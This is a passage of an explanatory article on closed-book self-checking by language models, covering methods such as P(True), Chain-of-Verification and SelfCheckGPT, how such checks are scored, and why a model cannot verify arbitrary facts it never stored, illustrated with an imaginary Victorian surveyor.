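# Can a language model check its own claims about rare entities and facts it never learned?

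## What closed-book self-checking is and how it is scored

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. Its output reads fluently even when it is false, and researchers call these fluent falsehoods hallucinations. One remedy that takes little effort is to give a statement back to the model that produced it and ask whether it is true. A self-check is any procedure in which the same model makes a claim and judges it. It is closed-book when the model cannot consult a search engine, document or database and must rely on what it learned in training.

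In an imaginary case, a user asks a model about Josiah Pell, a minor Victorian surveyor, and the model writes, "Josiah Pell was an English surveyor. He was born in Whitby in 1811. He died in Halifax, Nova Scotia." The surviving records confirm his nationality, trade and birthplace, but put his birth in 1814 and his death in Boston. The user, who has not seen the records, asks the model, with search switched off, whether each of its claims is true.

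### Facts in weights, claims in sentences

Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a very large body of text well. Facts such as capital cities and dates end up in the weights because they improve the predictions, and they make up the model's parametric knowledge. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested how much of this knowledge models hold by training them to answer questions given only the question. They called the task "closed-book question answering", after exams for which students must memorise everything beforehand. Larger models did better. On one set of quiz questions, a model with 11 billion weights scored 42.3 and one with 220 million scored 23.8. They also warned that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular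 fact, and that their model produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure.

Two experiments from 2026 show more clearly that a model's closed-book answers depend on its training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model with three billion weights scored 3.8% on a closed-book test of simple facts when trained on anonymised text, and 40.3% when trained on ordinary text. But a model can't always recall a fact that was in its training data. Every model in *NanoKnow* (2026) answered far more questions when it was also given a passage from its own training data that contained the answer. So even if one county history in the training data mentions Pell, the model may still be unable to recall his birth year.

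The three sentences must be split into smaller statements before anyone can check them, because "He was born in Whitby in 1811" is half right and no single verdict fits it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) proposed the unit that most later work uses, the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. From here on, "claim" means an atomic fact. Sentences written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Pell's biography contains five claims: he was English, he was a surveyor, he was born in Whitby, he was born in 1811, and he died in Halifax. A language model can split the sentences, though Min and colleagues had people revise the result.

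Some sentences contain nothing that can be checked. If the model had added that Pell was a man of quiet courage, no record could settle the matter. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised earlier methods for treating every statement as verifiable. A claim marked unsupported may also still be true. Min and colleagues checked whether Wikipedia supported each claim, not whether it was true, and they counted as unsupported some claims that Wikipedia merely failed to mention. If Wikipedia doesn't mention a major role for a film star, that is good evidence against the claim, but a similar omission about Pell would be very little evidence.

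### Three ways for a model to check itself

The simplest self-check is to ask the model directly whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question, an answer the model had itself proposed, and two options, (A) True and (B) False. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so they could read off the probability that "(A)" comes next, which they call P(True). For the question "When was Josiah Pell born?" and the proposed answer "1811", P(True) might be 0.6. Min and colleagues gave the model only the claim, followed by "True or False?". When a company did not expose its model's probabilities, they used whichever word the model wrote.

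It is harder for a model to judge its own answer than someone else's. The model already found its own answer plausible, so that answer tends to lie near the border between what it would accept and what it would reject. The model also usually has no explicit marker of which words in its context are its own. Kadavath and colleagues got better judgments on short answers by showing the model five of its sampled answers to the question before asking about one of them.

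Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed at Meta, replaces the true-or-false question with a small investigation:

1. The model drafts an answer, here the three sentences about Pell.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would test it, such as "When was Josiah Pell born?" and "Where did Josiah Pell die?"
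3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

Most of the design effort went into the third step. A model that can see its own draft tends to repeat the draft's errors, so its answers are a weak check on it. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore compared a version that plans and answers in one prompt with versions that hide the draft, which did better. They also tried adding a prompt that cross-checks each new answer against the original sentence.

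One of their examples shows how such a procedure can help without outside sources. Asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton; asked where Hillary Clinton was born, it answered Chicago. The model had learned the fact but did not use it when writing the list. It may never have learned the fact about Pell, in which case the third step produces a second guess. If that guess is 1811 again, it counts as confirmation. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this danger for specialised fields such as engineering. If the guess is 1820, the model replaces one wrong year with another. Dhuliawala and colleagues accept that the model's overall capabilities limit the method.

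The evidence is mixed on whether open questions work better than true-or-false ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues found open questions somewhat more accurate, and noticed in a few examples that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained. Min and colleagues found open questions less accurate in their own checker, and attributed this to their lack of control over which questions the model generated.

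The third procedure compares a model's answers with one another, without asking the model whether they are true. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had a model write a passage, then write twenty more in answer to the same request, with more randomness in its word choice. They reasoned that a statement that recurs across the samples probably rests on something the model learned, while one that appears only once is probably made up. For example, a model trained on many mentions of Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer" after "Lionel Messi is a", but spreads it over many professions after "John Smith is a", so repeated attempts will give different answers.

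One version of SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence by showing the model that sentence beside each of the twenty samples and asking whether the sample supports it. Each yes counts as 0 and each no as 1, and the score is the average. Suppose all twenty new biographies describe Pell as a surveyor, but only five give 1811 as his birth year. The surveyor claim then scores 0, and the birth-year claim scores 15/20, or 0.75, which marks it as suspect.

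*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a related measure for short answers, semantic entropy. To compute it, one samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing (each must imply the other, so "1811" and "in the year 1811" belong together), and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. If group *i* holds a share *p*ᵢ of the answers, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. Ten answers to "When was Josiah Pell born?" that split into five for 1811, three for 1814 and two for 1820 give about 1.03. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give the maximum, about 2.30.

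Agreement is only a proxy for truth. If a popular web page misprinted Pell's birth year and others copied it, all twenty biographies could agree on 1811, and the claim would pass the check.

### Scoring a check

Suppose the direct question, put five times, produced these probabilities for Pell's five claims.

| Claim | Records | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Pell was a surveyor | true | 0.9 |
| Pell was English | true | 0.7 |
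| Pell was born in 1811 | false | 0.6 |
| Pell was born in Whitby | true | 0.4 |
| Pell died in Halifax | false | 0.3 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate true claims from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Three true and two false claims make six pairs. The true claim has the higher score in five of them. In the sixth, the true claim, Whitby, has a score of 0.4 and the false claim, 1811, has 0.6. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

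AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.83, although the model would then give only 0.45 to the claim it is most confident in. Halving would damage calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. About 70% of the claims that a calibrated model scores at 0.7 are true. Checking this takes many more than five claims. Kadavath and colleagues sort predictions into ten equally filled bins and average the gap in each bin between the probability given and the share that proved correct. They also report the Brier score, the mean squared distance between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), which reflects both calibration and separation. The Brier score is 0.18 for the table and 0.30 for the halved scores, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5.

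A model with no relevant information can still be well calibrated. Suppose a model has no information about Pell or anyone like him, but 60% of its claims about such people are true because they follow common patterns, such as most surveyors in an English-language corpus being English. If it gives every claim a probability of 0.6, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it can't separate true claims from false ones. Calibration is also easier to fix afterwards than AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the poor calibration of a model trained to be a helpful assistant by applying one uniform adjustment to its probabilities, but an adjustment that keeps claims in the same order can't raise AUROC.

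Plain accuracy can overstate a checker's ability. If nine claims in ten are true, a checker that always answers "true" is right 90% of the time. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) correct for this in *The Future of Facts* by subtracting the score of always answering "true" or always answering "false", whichever is higher. They also point out that how hard the test is depends on the choice of false claims, since a model will reject "The capital of France is Banana" far more readily than "The capital of France is London". A self-check involves the harder kind, because the model wrote the false claims itself.

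*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as a model's refusal to provide an answer. A model can use a self-check to abstain by stating only the claims that score above some threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, Pell's biography keeps three claims, two of them true, but loses the correct birthplace. At 0.65 it also loses the wrong birth year, and the two remaining claims are both true. Accuracy rises as the number of claims falls, so neither figure means much without the other. Min and colleagues exclude abstentions from their score, and they recommend reporting the share of refusals and the number of claims per answer alongside it. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of their requests for a biography, while the older InstructGPT declined 0.5%.

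### Judging a claim and noticing a gap

Closed-book self-checking involves two different abilities. Judging that "Pell was born in 1811" is false requires some information about when he was born, but noticing that one lacks this information may require much less. Someone who has never heard of Pell can immediately say that they don't know his birth year.

Kadavath and colleagues drew the same distinction between questions about the world and questions about the model. P(True) concerns the world, because the correctness of a proposed answer doesn't depend on the model, even though the model produced it. For questions about the model, they trained a separate output, P(IK), the probability that "I know", which is computed from the question alone. To build the training data, they sampled thirty answers to each question. If twenty were right, they included the question twenty times with the label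 "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know". Such a predictor might learn only how hard questions are in general and nothing about the particular model. They addressed this worry only in part, by showing that two models with different training data each predicted their own successes somewhat better than the other's.

The three self-checks rely on the two abilities to different degrees. The direct question has no "I can't tell" option, so a P(True) near 0.5 could mean that the model has conflicting information about Pell or none. Sampling comes closer to detecting a gap. Twenty biographies that give a dozen different birth years are good evidence that the model lacks the year, but they do not identify 1814 as the right one. Chain-of-Verification depends most on the model having the fact, since its last step uses the new answers to rewrite the draft. However, a model can sometimes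 judge a fact that it cannot produce. In experiments by Davidson and colleagues, models learned to recognise a newly taught fact as correct before they could supply it unprompted.

An early study already showed the difference between the two abilities. In *Language Models as Fact Checkers?*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2020) made what they believed was the first attempt to use a language model as a fact checker with no outside evidence. They hid the final name or date in a claim, had the model BERT fill the blank, and trained a classifier to compare the two versions and label the claim supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The classifier was right 49% of the time, against 33% for guessing and 48.8% for a baseline that could search Wikipedia. It did worst on "not enough information", with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.24, against 0.57 for supported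 claims and 0.51 for refuted ones. But that label meant Wikipedia lacked the evidence, so the test did not measure whether BERT's own weights held the fact.

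## The different ways a model can lack a fact

Whether a self-check can help with Pell's birth year depends on why the model got the year wrong. Whatever the reason, the wrong answer looks much the same, a fluent sentence with a plausible date. The right date may never have appeared in the training data, or may have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, or the model may have learned it but fail to produce it. It may also have learned many facts about a person but not the one in question.

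### Absent, too rare, out of reach, or only partly known

Suppose the only record of Pell's baptism is in a parish register that nobody has put online. The year of the baptism is then absent from the training text, so no further questioning can get it out of the model's weights. Events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, are absent in the same way. In both cases, a self-check can at most detect that the information is missing. A claim that passes the check does so by luck or because it fits a general pattern.

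Now suppose that one county history in the training text gives the year as 1814. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which makes the current passage slightly more likely. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, explains why a single passage has so little lasting effect. A fact's expected effect on the weights is proportional to how often it appears, and later steps on more common material can overwrite it. The model can also lower its prediction error more easily by learning what kind of year usually follows "born in" for a Victorian surveyor. It can then produce a likely year without having stored the real one. A self-check works only slightly better here than when the fact is absent from the training text. The passage might make 1814 slightly more likely than the neighbouring years,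 and the models that Davidson and colleagues taught new facts could recognise a fact before they could supply it. But so small an effect may not outweigh the general pattern.

A model can also fail to recall a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of the rock band Oasis, who played their first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played but fail when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. Self-checking can help most in this case, because the model may recall the fact if the question is reworded or if it spends more time on the same question.

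The remaining case is a familiar entity with one unknown attribute. A model will have seen a great deal about the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, but probably not who made the tall hat he wears in his best-known photograph. The hatter's name may be absent from the training text, too rare in it for the model to learn, or stored but not retrievable. This case differs from the others because the model can easily recall other facts about Brunel, so a check based only on how familiar he is would miss an invented hatter. A useful check has to detect that the model lacks this particular fact.

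### Recall follows frequency

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) is the classic study of how correct answers relate to how often a fact appears in training text. The researchers used models whose training text is public, and ran a program that recognises names over 2.1 terabytes of that text. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and called these the relevant documents. The count is rough. When they read one relevant document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

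Even so, the relationship was strong. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Questions about rare things might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues tested people on a second set of questions, with the source text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

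They also tested the link by training a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of English web pages. They then drew 100 quiz questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only ever had a few. The second model also had 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall, so they compared the two only on the questions whose documents they had deleted.

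Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question for which their counting program found no relevant document, reasoning that the program had probably made a mistake. This matters for self-checks because their results therefore cover only facts that are rare in training text, not facts that are absent from it.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested how a model's accuracy varies with the popularity of the entity it is asked about. Its dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions, made by sampling facts of 16 kinds (occupation, author, director, country and so on) from the database Wikidata and putting each into a fixed question template. The paper measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. GPT-3, then one of the largest models, answered 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects,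 its strongest version answered 19% correctly, and a model with only six billion weights answered 15%. Larger models were more accurate mostly on questions about popular subjects.

The link between a subject's popularity and a model's accuracy varied by kind of fact. Models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, which Mallen and colleagues attributed to guessing, since a person's name often suggests their nationality. On questions about colour, models tended to give the most common answer, such as red. Directors and authors are harder to guess, and accuracy on those questions rose clearly with popularity. So a correct answer about an obscure subject doesn't prove that the model has learned the fact, and neither does a self-check that correctly judges the claim true.

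Page views are a weak stand-in for training frequency. Mallen and colleagues chose them because they are easy to collect, whereas companies often keep their training text private. But page views measure how many people read a page, and a popular page may contain facts that few other documents repeat. They are also counted per subject rather than per fact. Many people read Brunel's page, for example, but that doesn't help a model learn the name of his hatter. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning the subject of a question predicted accuracy only because well-known subjects tend to share more documents with the answer. Among questions where subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. Neither group ran this test on page views, but they seem unlikely to do better.

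### Facts that are stored and out of reach

These studies counted right and wrong answers, but a wrong answer about a rare fact could mean either that the model had not stored the fact in training or that the question had failed to elicit it. Researchers usually assumed the first and blamed the model's limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues set out to distinguish these two causes.

They define a fact as a statement that links two entities, a subject that appears first in the source text and an object that appears later. In the Oasis example, the band is the subject and the club is the object. A direct question asks for the object ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and a reverse question asks for the subject.

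To test whether a model has stored the fact, they recreate the conditions under which it probably learned it. They show it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the object appears and have it finish the sentence, or they show it the same passage with a direct question in place of the last sentence. To test whether the model knows the fact, they ask four ordinary questions without the passage, two direct and two reverse, each pair in two wordings. The model answers every item eight times. If *c* answers are correct and *i* are incorrect, the item's grade is

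*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

which leaves out refusals and answers too vague to mark. With *E* for the two passage tests and *K* for the four questions, the definitions are:

- the model encodes the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one *q* in *E*;
- the model knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every *q* in *K*.

The model must answer the passage tests without reasoning first, because reasoning might let it work out the fact instead of reproducing it. Calderon and colleagues test it on the four questions both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes intermediate text before answering.

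To build a benchmark called WikiProfile, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, write questions about them, and use Google Search to discard questions with more than one good answer. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on the 2,150 facts that remained. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for five of those models.

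| Model | Not stored | Stored, never recalled | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Not stored, but right with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |

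The old explanation holds for a small model such as Gemma 3 1B (one billion weights), which gives most of its wrong answers because it never stored the facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answer without thinking, they fail to recall between 26% and 34% of them.

In ten of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested, the gap between rare and popular facts was also larger in recall than in encoding. They counted facts as rare if they came from the least-viewed fifth of pages and popular if they came from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95.8% of the rare facts and 99.3% of the popular ones, a gap of 3.5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 61.2% of the rare ones and 82.5% of the popular ones, a gap of about 21 points. (The paper's main text gives Gemini 3 Pro an encoding gap of 5 points, but its charts show that figure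 for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.)

The definitions alone would produce part of this pattern, because encoding takes at least one success in two tests and knowing takes four in four. Suppose a model passes each item about popular facts with probability 0.9 and each item about rare ones with probability 0.8, all independently. It would "encode" 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, and "know" 66% and 41%. The gap between popular and rare facts would be 3 points for encoding and 25 for knowing, even with no difference between storage and recall. Real items are not independent, since a model that fails one wording of a question will often fail the other, which makes the effect smaller. But the 21-point gap probably overstates how much worse recall is than storage for rare facts.

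Thinking provides better evidence that facts a model has encoded but can't directly recall differ from facts it never encoded. In models trained to think at length, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the first group but only about 5% to 20% of the second. We would expect some difference if the passage tests merely picked out easier questions, but this one is large. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model recall what it has stored, since each fact they tested takes a single step and leaves little to deduce. They concede that a model may also lack the related facts it would need to infer an answer it never stored.

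Thinking also narrowed the recall gap between rare and popular facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

### What a second look can recover

Gemini 3 Pro stores about 96 of every 100 facts from the least viewed pages and recalls about 59 of them without thinking. It has stored about 37 of the 41 it misses, and thinking recovers about 19 of those, nearly half of all its misses. So at least on these pages, when the model gets a rare fact wrong, it usually has the right answer in its weights. This is a strong argument for having a model reconsider its answers about rare facts, and it contradicts the common assumption that a model can't fix its mistakes about obscure things.

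It is weaker than it first appears, partly because a fact counts as unknown if the model fails any of the four questions. In 47% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures without thinking, it answered the direct questions correctly and failed only the reverse ones. A self-check of Pell's biography asks mostly direct questions ("When was Josiah Pell born?"), and a model that can answer those does not need the second look.

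Judging an answer also differs from thinking about a question. Calderon and colleagues did not show any model its own wrong answer and ask whether it was true. Their closest test was a multiple-choice version of each question, with the right answer among four options. In this version, the reverse questions were no longer harder. GPT-5 produced the right answer to the reverse questions for 74.0% of the facts it encoded, but picked it out of four options for 90.7%. This suggests that a model can often recognise a fact that it can't produce. Random guessing can't explain this, since a guesser would pass any one question only about 3% of the time. In a self-check, though, the right answer may not be shown. The model sees its own false claim, which it has already found plausible, whereas another model wrote the three wrong options in the multiple-choice test.

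The largest difficulty is that a model can't identify which of its errors a second look can fix. Thinking produces an answer whether or not the fact is in the weights. If thinking recovers half of the stored facts that a model misses and a tenth of the others, a second look corrects 46 of 100 wrong answers when 90 of them concern stored facts. When only 10 do, it corrects 14 and leaves 86 wrong, some with a longer and more convincing explanation. Whether to trust a second look therefore depends on how much of the material the model has stored, and nobody knows that for a subject like Pell. Thinking can also lose facts that the model would have got right immediately, as Calderon and colleagues note, although they don't say how many.

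A model can also lose a stored fact at the last stage, when the program chooses words. Badhe and colleagues point out that the usual settings discard unlikely continuations before choosing. One common method keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a fixed total, such as 0.9, and drops the rest. If a model gives 1811 a probability of 0.5, 1812 a probability of 0.25, 1815 a probability of 0.2 and the true year, 1814, only 0.05, the first three already pass 0.9 and the model will never write 1814. Comparing twenty new biographies of Pell would not recover the year, because none of them would contain it. Asking the model directly about 1814 might work better, because the question supplies the year.

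Other researchers have looked for such facts in a model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Among them, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inside-Out* that a model holds facts that it fails to express. If they are right, a check that reads those states could correctly pass or reject a claim that the model's own true-or-false verdict gets wrong. Calderon and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, suggest instead that the model may recall these facts only in some contexts, so that the right prompt would bring them out without access to the internal states. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, but a user would need access to the internal states under the first, which companies rarely give, and the right prompt under the second. The passage tests show how much help that prompt may have to include. Someone checking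 a claim about Pell doesn't have a page of accurate text that stops just before his birth year, and if they did, they could probably look the year up.

### Beyond Wikipedia

All of these facts come from Wikipedia, which developers favour as training text. Calderon and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, because they wanted facts that even small models had a chance of storing. They took the facts from the opening paragraphs of pages, which hold what editors think most important. The rarest fifth therefore comes from the least-read part of one of the best-covered collections on the web. Pell, with a line or two in a county history, would not have been in their sample. Frontier models have stored nearly all facts of this sort, but it would be a mistake to extend the 95% figure to parish registers, local newspapers or the staff pages of small firms.

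Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rarer material in the part of a large web collection that a standard quality filter would throw away. They had a model find pairs of pages that contradict each other, and turned the contradictions into questions with two documented answers. For example, one site gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. The 1,094 questions that remained after a web search for independent support and a human review make up ElephantBench. They asked 32 models these questions without providing any sources, and told the models to give every value they recalled, to give only one if they knew only one, and to say so if they knew none.

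The strongest models did well by the lower standard. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 missed both answers, or included a wrong one, on only 2% to 3% of the questions. They gave both answers on about half of the questions and just one on most of the rest. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of outright failures fell from 81% for the smallest model to 8.5% for the largest.

This doesn't quite extend the WikiProfile result to the neglected parts of the web. The filter discards pages for poor writing or layout, and such a page can be about a famous person. Besides Mother Teresa, the questions cover Marilyn Monroe's death and Frederick Douglass's birth year. Pan and colleagues also kept a question only if independent public sources, such as Wikipedia, confirmed both answers, which removes any fact recorded only on a single obscure page. A question with two acceptable answers is also easier to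 get right than a question with one.

Averaged over all 32 models, 39% of answers to questions about people, organisations and events gave both accounts, against 12% for government and civic affairs and 6% for consumer products. In those last two areas, about a third of the answers gave neither account or contained an error. Pan and colleagues suggest that prices, vote counts and exact dates appear less often in training text than prominent people do. They could not see the models' training text, so they counted supporting pages in their own collection. Models recalled both accounts more often when more pages supported the less common one. This is consistent with the 2022 findings, but it is a correlation, and no one tested it by deleting documents.

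Self-checking is a problem on the half of the questions where even the best models recall only one account. Some of these omissions are harmless, because the second account is a mistake or answers a slightly different question. For example, models that gave both dates for Mother Teresa's birth usually explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. Other omissions matter more. When asked the dollar price of the Freedom 251, a very cheap Indian smartphone, 24 of the 32 models gave one of the two reported figures, almost always about $4, and none gave both $4 and $7. A model that had learned only the $4 figure would probably reject the claim that the phone cost $7 with some confidence, because it would not know about the second report.

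## Why a model cannot verify an arbitrary fact it never stored

A model that has learned only one price for the Freedom 251 can compare the other price with it. For many facts about obscure people, the model has nothing to compare a claim with. Suppose it adds to Pell's biography that his birthday was 12 March, but the real date appears only in the parish register, which nobody has put online. Pell's birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that nobody can work it out from other facts, such as his trade, his parents or his home town.

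The case against checking this claim closed-book has four steps:

1. A closed-book verdict depends only on the model's weights, the prompt, and any random numbers that the program uses when it chooses words.
2. The weights hold no information about Pell's birthday. Training would have produced the same weights if he had been born on another day, because the training text would have been the same.
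3. The prompt holds no information about it either. It contains the date 12 March, but the model made that date up.
4. The verdict is therefore just as likely to be "true" when the claim is false as when it is true.

Two histories could differ only in Pell's birthday, 12 March in one and 9 October in the other. The training text is the same in both, so the model is the same and gives the same verdict on whether Pell was born on 12 March. That verdict is right in one history and wrong in the other, and nothing inside the model shows which history is real.

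The model's score can reflect how plausible a claim sounds. The model can reject 30 February, and among real dates it may prefer those that turn up often in biographies. But a date that sounds plausible is no more likely to be Pell's, so the AUROC is 0.5 across many such claims.

The argument applies to every self-check described so far, because asking again in a fresh prompt, comparing twenty biographies, reasoning at length and reading the model's internal states are all computations on the same weights and prompt. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation can extract more information about a quantity than its inputs contain. A larger model trained on the same text has the same problem. If a single county history in that text does give the birthday, the weights may hold a faint trace of it, and a check can beat chance only by as much as that trace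 allows.

### Right 364 times in 365

Ignoring leap years, a guessed birthday is right about 1 time in 365. A checker that rejects every guess is therefore right 364 times in 365 without knowing anyone's birthday. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces models' knowledge back to their training data, defines a self-check's accuracy as the share of verdicts that match the truth, so this checker would score 99.7%. *LUMOS* also computes recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and this checker would score zero.

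If the checker has to choose between Pell's real birthday and another date picked at random, it can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. Its 99.7% accuracy came entirely from wrong dates outnumbering the right one by 364 to 1, and a test with one of each removes that advantage.

Rejecting everything can stop a user from copying an invented date into a family tree. But the same checker would also reject the right date if the user found it in the register and asked about it. Even a correct rejection doesn't bring the user much closer to the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn, so a checker would be right to reject all three dates, but that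 would still leave 362 others.

### "No support" and "false"

A P(True) of about 0.003 for 12 March can arise in two ways. The model may have stored a different date, 9 October, which rules out 12 March. Or it may have stored no date and spread its probability evenly, which gives each day 1/365. The model has grounds for calling the claim false only in the first case. In the second, it has no support for the claim. A user who sees only the score can't tell the two cases apart. Asking about other dates would help, because a model that has stored 9 October will give that date a high score.

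When a model has no support for a claim, the claim's score depends on how many answers are possible. If the model has no information about Pell's first child, the claim that the child was a boy gets about 0.5. A cut-off of 0.4 would pass that claim and reject the one about the birthday, even though the model has no information about either.

In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. They checked a sample of claims against Wikipedia and a selection of websites, marking each one supported, refuted or insufficient, which separates contradicted claims from those the evidence could not settle. In a random sample, 68.4% of claims were supported and 30.5% were insufficient, leaving about 1% that the sources contradicted. The error rate would be about 32% if every unsupported claim counted as false, but about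 1% if only the contradicted ones did. Saeed and Razniewski say that the evidence cannot show whether the undecided claims are rare knowledge or plausible inventions. A closed-book checker likewise cannot tell whether a claim is true or invented when its weights hold nothing about it.

### A high AUROC without judging any claim

A checker can have an excellent AUROC without using the content of the claims it scores. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims. It has stored the facts behind 600 of them, and 95% of those claims are true. It has not stored the facts behind the other 400, and 5% of those are true by luck. The checker detects only whether the model has stored the fact, and scores the claim 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't.

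| | True claims | False claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 570 | 30 | 1 |
| Unknown facts | 20 | 380 | 0 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | |

Pairing each true claim with each false one gives 590 × 410 = 241,900 pairs. The true claim has the higher score in 570 × 380 = 216,600 pairs, and the two tie in 24,700. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 228,950/241,900, or about 0.95. Within each group, every claim has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

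This checker would be useful, because a user who kept only the claims that scored 1 would have a list that is 95% true, compared with 59% for the full list. But the checker can't find the 30 false claims among the known facts or the 20 true ones among the unknown facts.

The checker's AUROC also depends on the mix of claims in the test. With 100 claims about known facts and 900 about unknown ones, and the same shares true, it falls to 0.84. If the mix stays at 600 and 400 but half of the claims about unknown facts are true, as with the sex of Pell's first child, it falls to 0.80. On a test of only unknown facts, it is 0.5. The checker is the same in every case, so published scores from different sets of questions may not be comparable.

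A high AUROC for a self-check is easier to interpret when the paper also reports separate results on known and unknown facts, or at least on popular and obscure subjects. Pairs of true and false claims about the same fact, such as Pell's birth in 1814 and his birth in 1811, are better still, because a checker that detects only whether the model has information about Pell's birth year will give both claims the same score. The score of a crude baseline, such as one that sees only the subject's page views, also helps. For detectors that read a model's internal states, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) similarly recommends comparison with naive classifiers, and tuning on one dataset and testing on another. As far as its researchers knew, nobody had evaluated a detector that relies purely on internal states in this way.

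### Facts seen exactly once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum for how often a model states facts it never saw. The result applies only to arbitrary facts, such as what a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday and where. It does not cover systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can get right by learning a rule. Kalai and Vempala also made the conditions as favorable to the model as they could. Every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, the documents are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and the model writes without a prompt.

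The proof uses a statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose each of 10,000 documents states one fact, and 2,000 of those facts appear in only one document. The method then estimates that about 20% of further documents from the same source would state a fact not found in the first 10,000. Facts that appear only once could easily have been missed, so their number indicates how many similar facts were missed.

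Kalai and Vempala then assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that if it produces each of a group of statements with probability *z*, those statements have an average probability of *z* in real text. This differs from the earlier sense of calibration, which concerned stated confidence. Since about 20% of real documents state facts that are new to the model, about 20% of a calibrated model's output must consist of statements it has not seen. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

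In the simplest version of the bound, with probability at least 99% over the training data,

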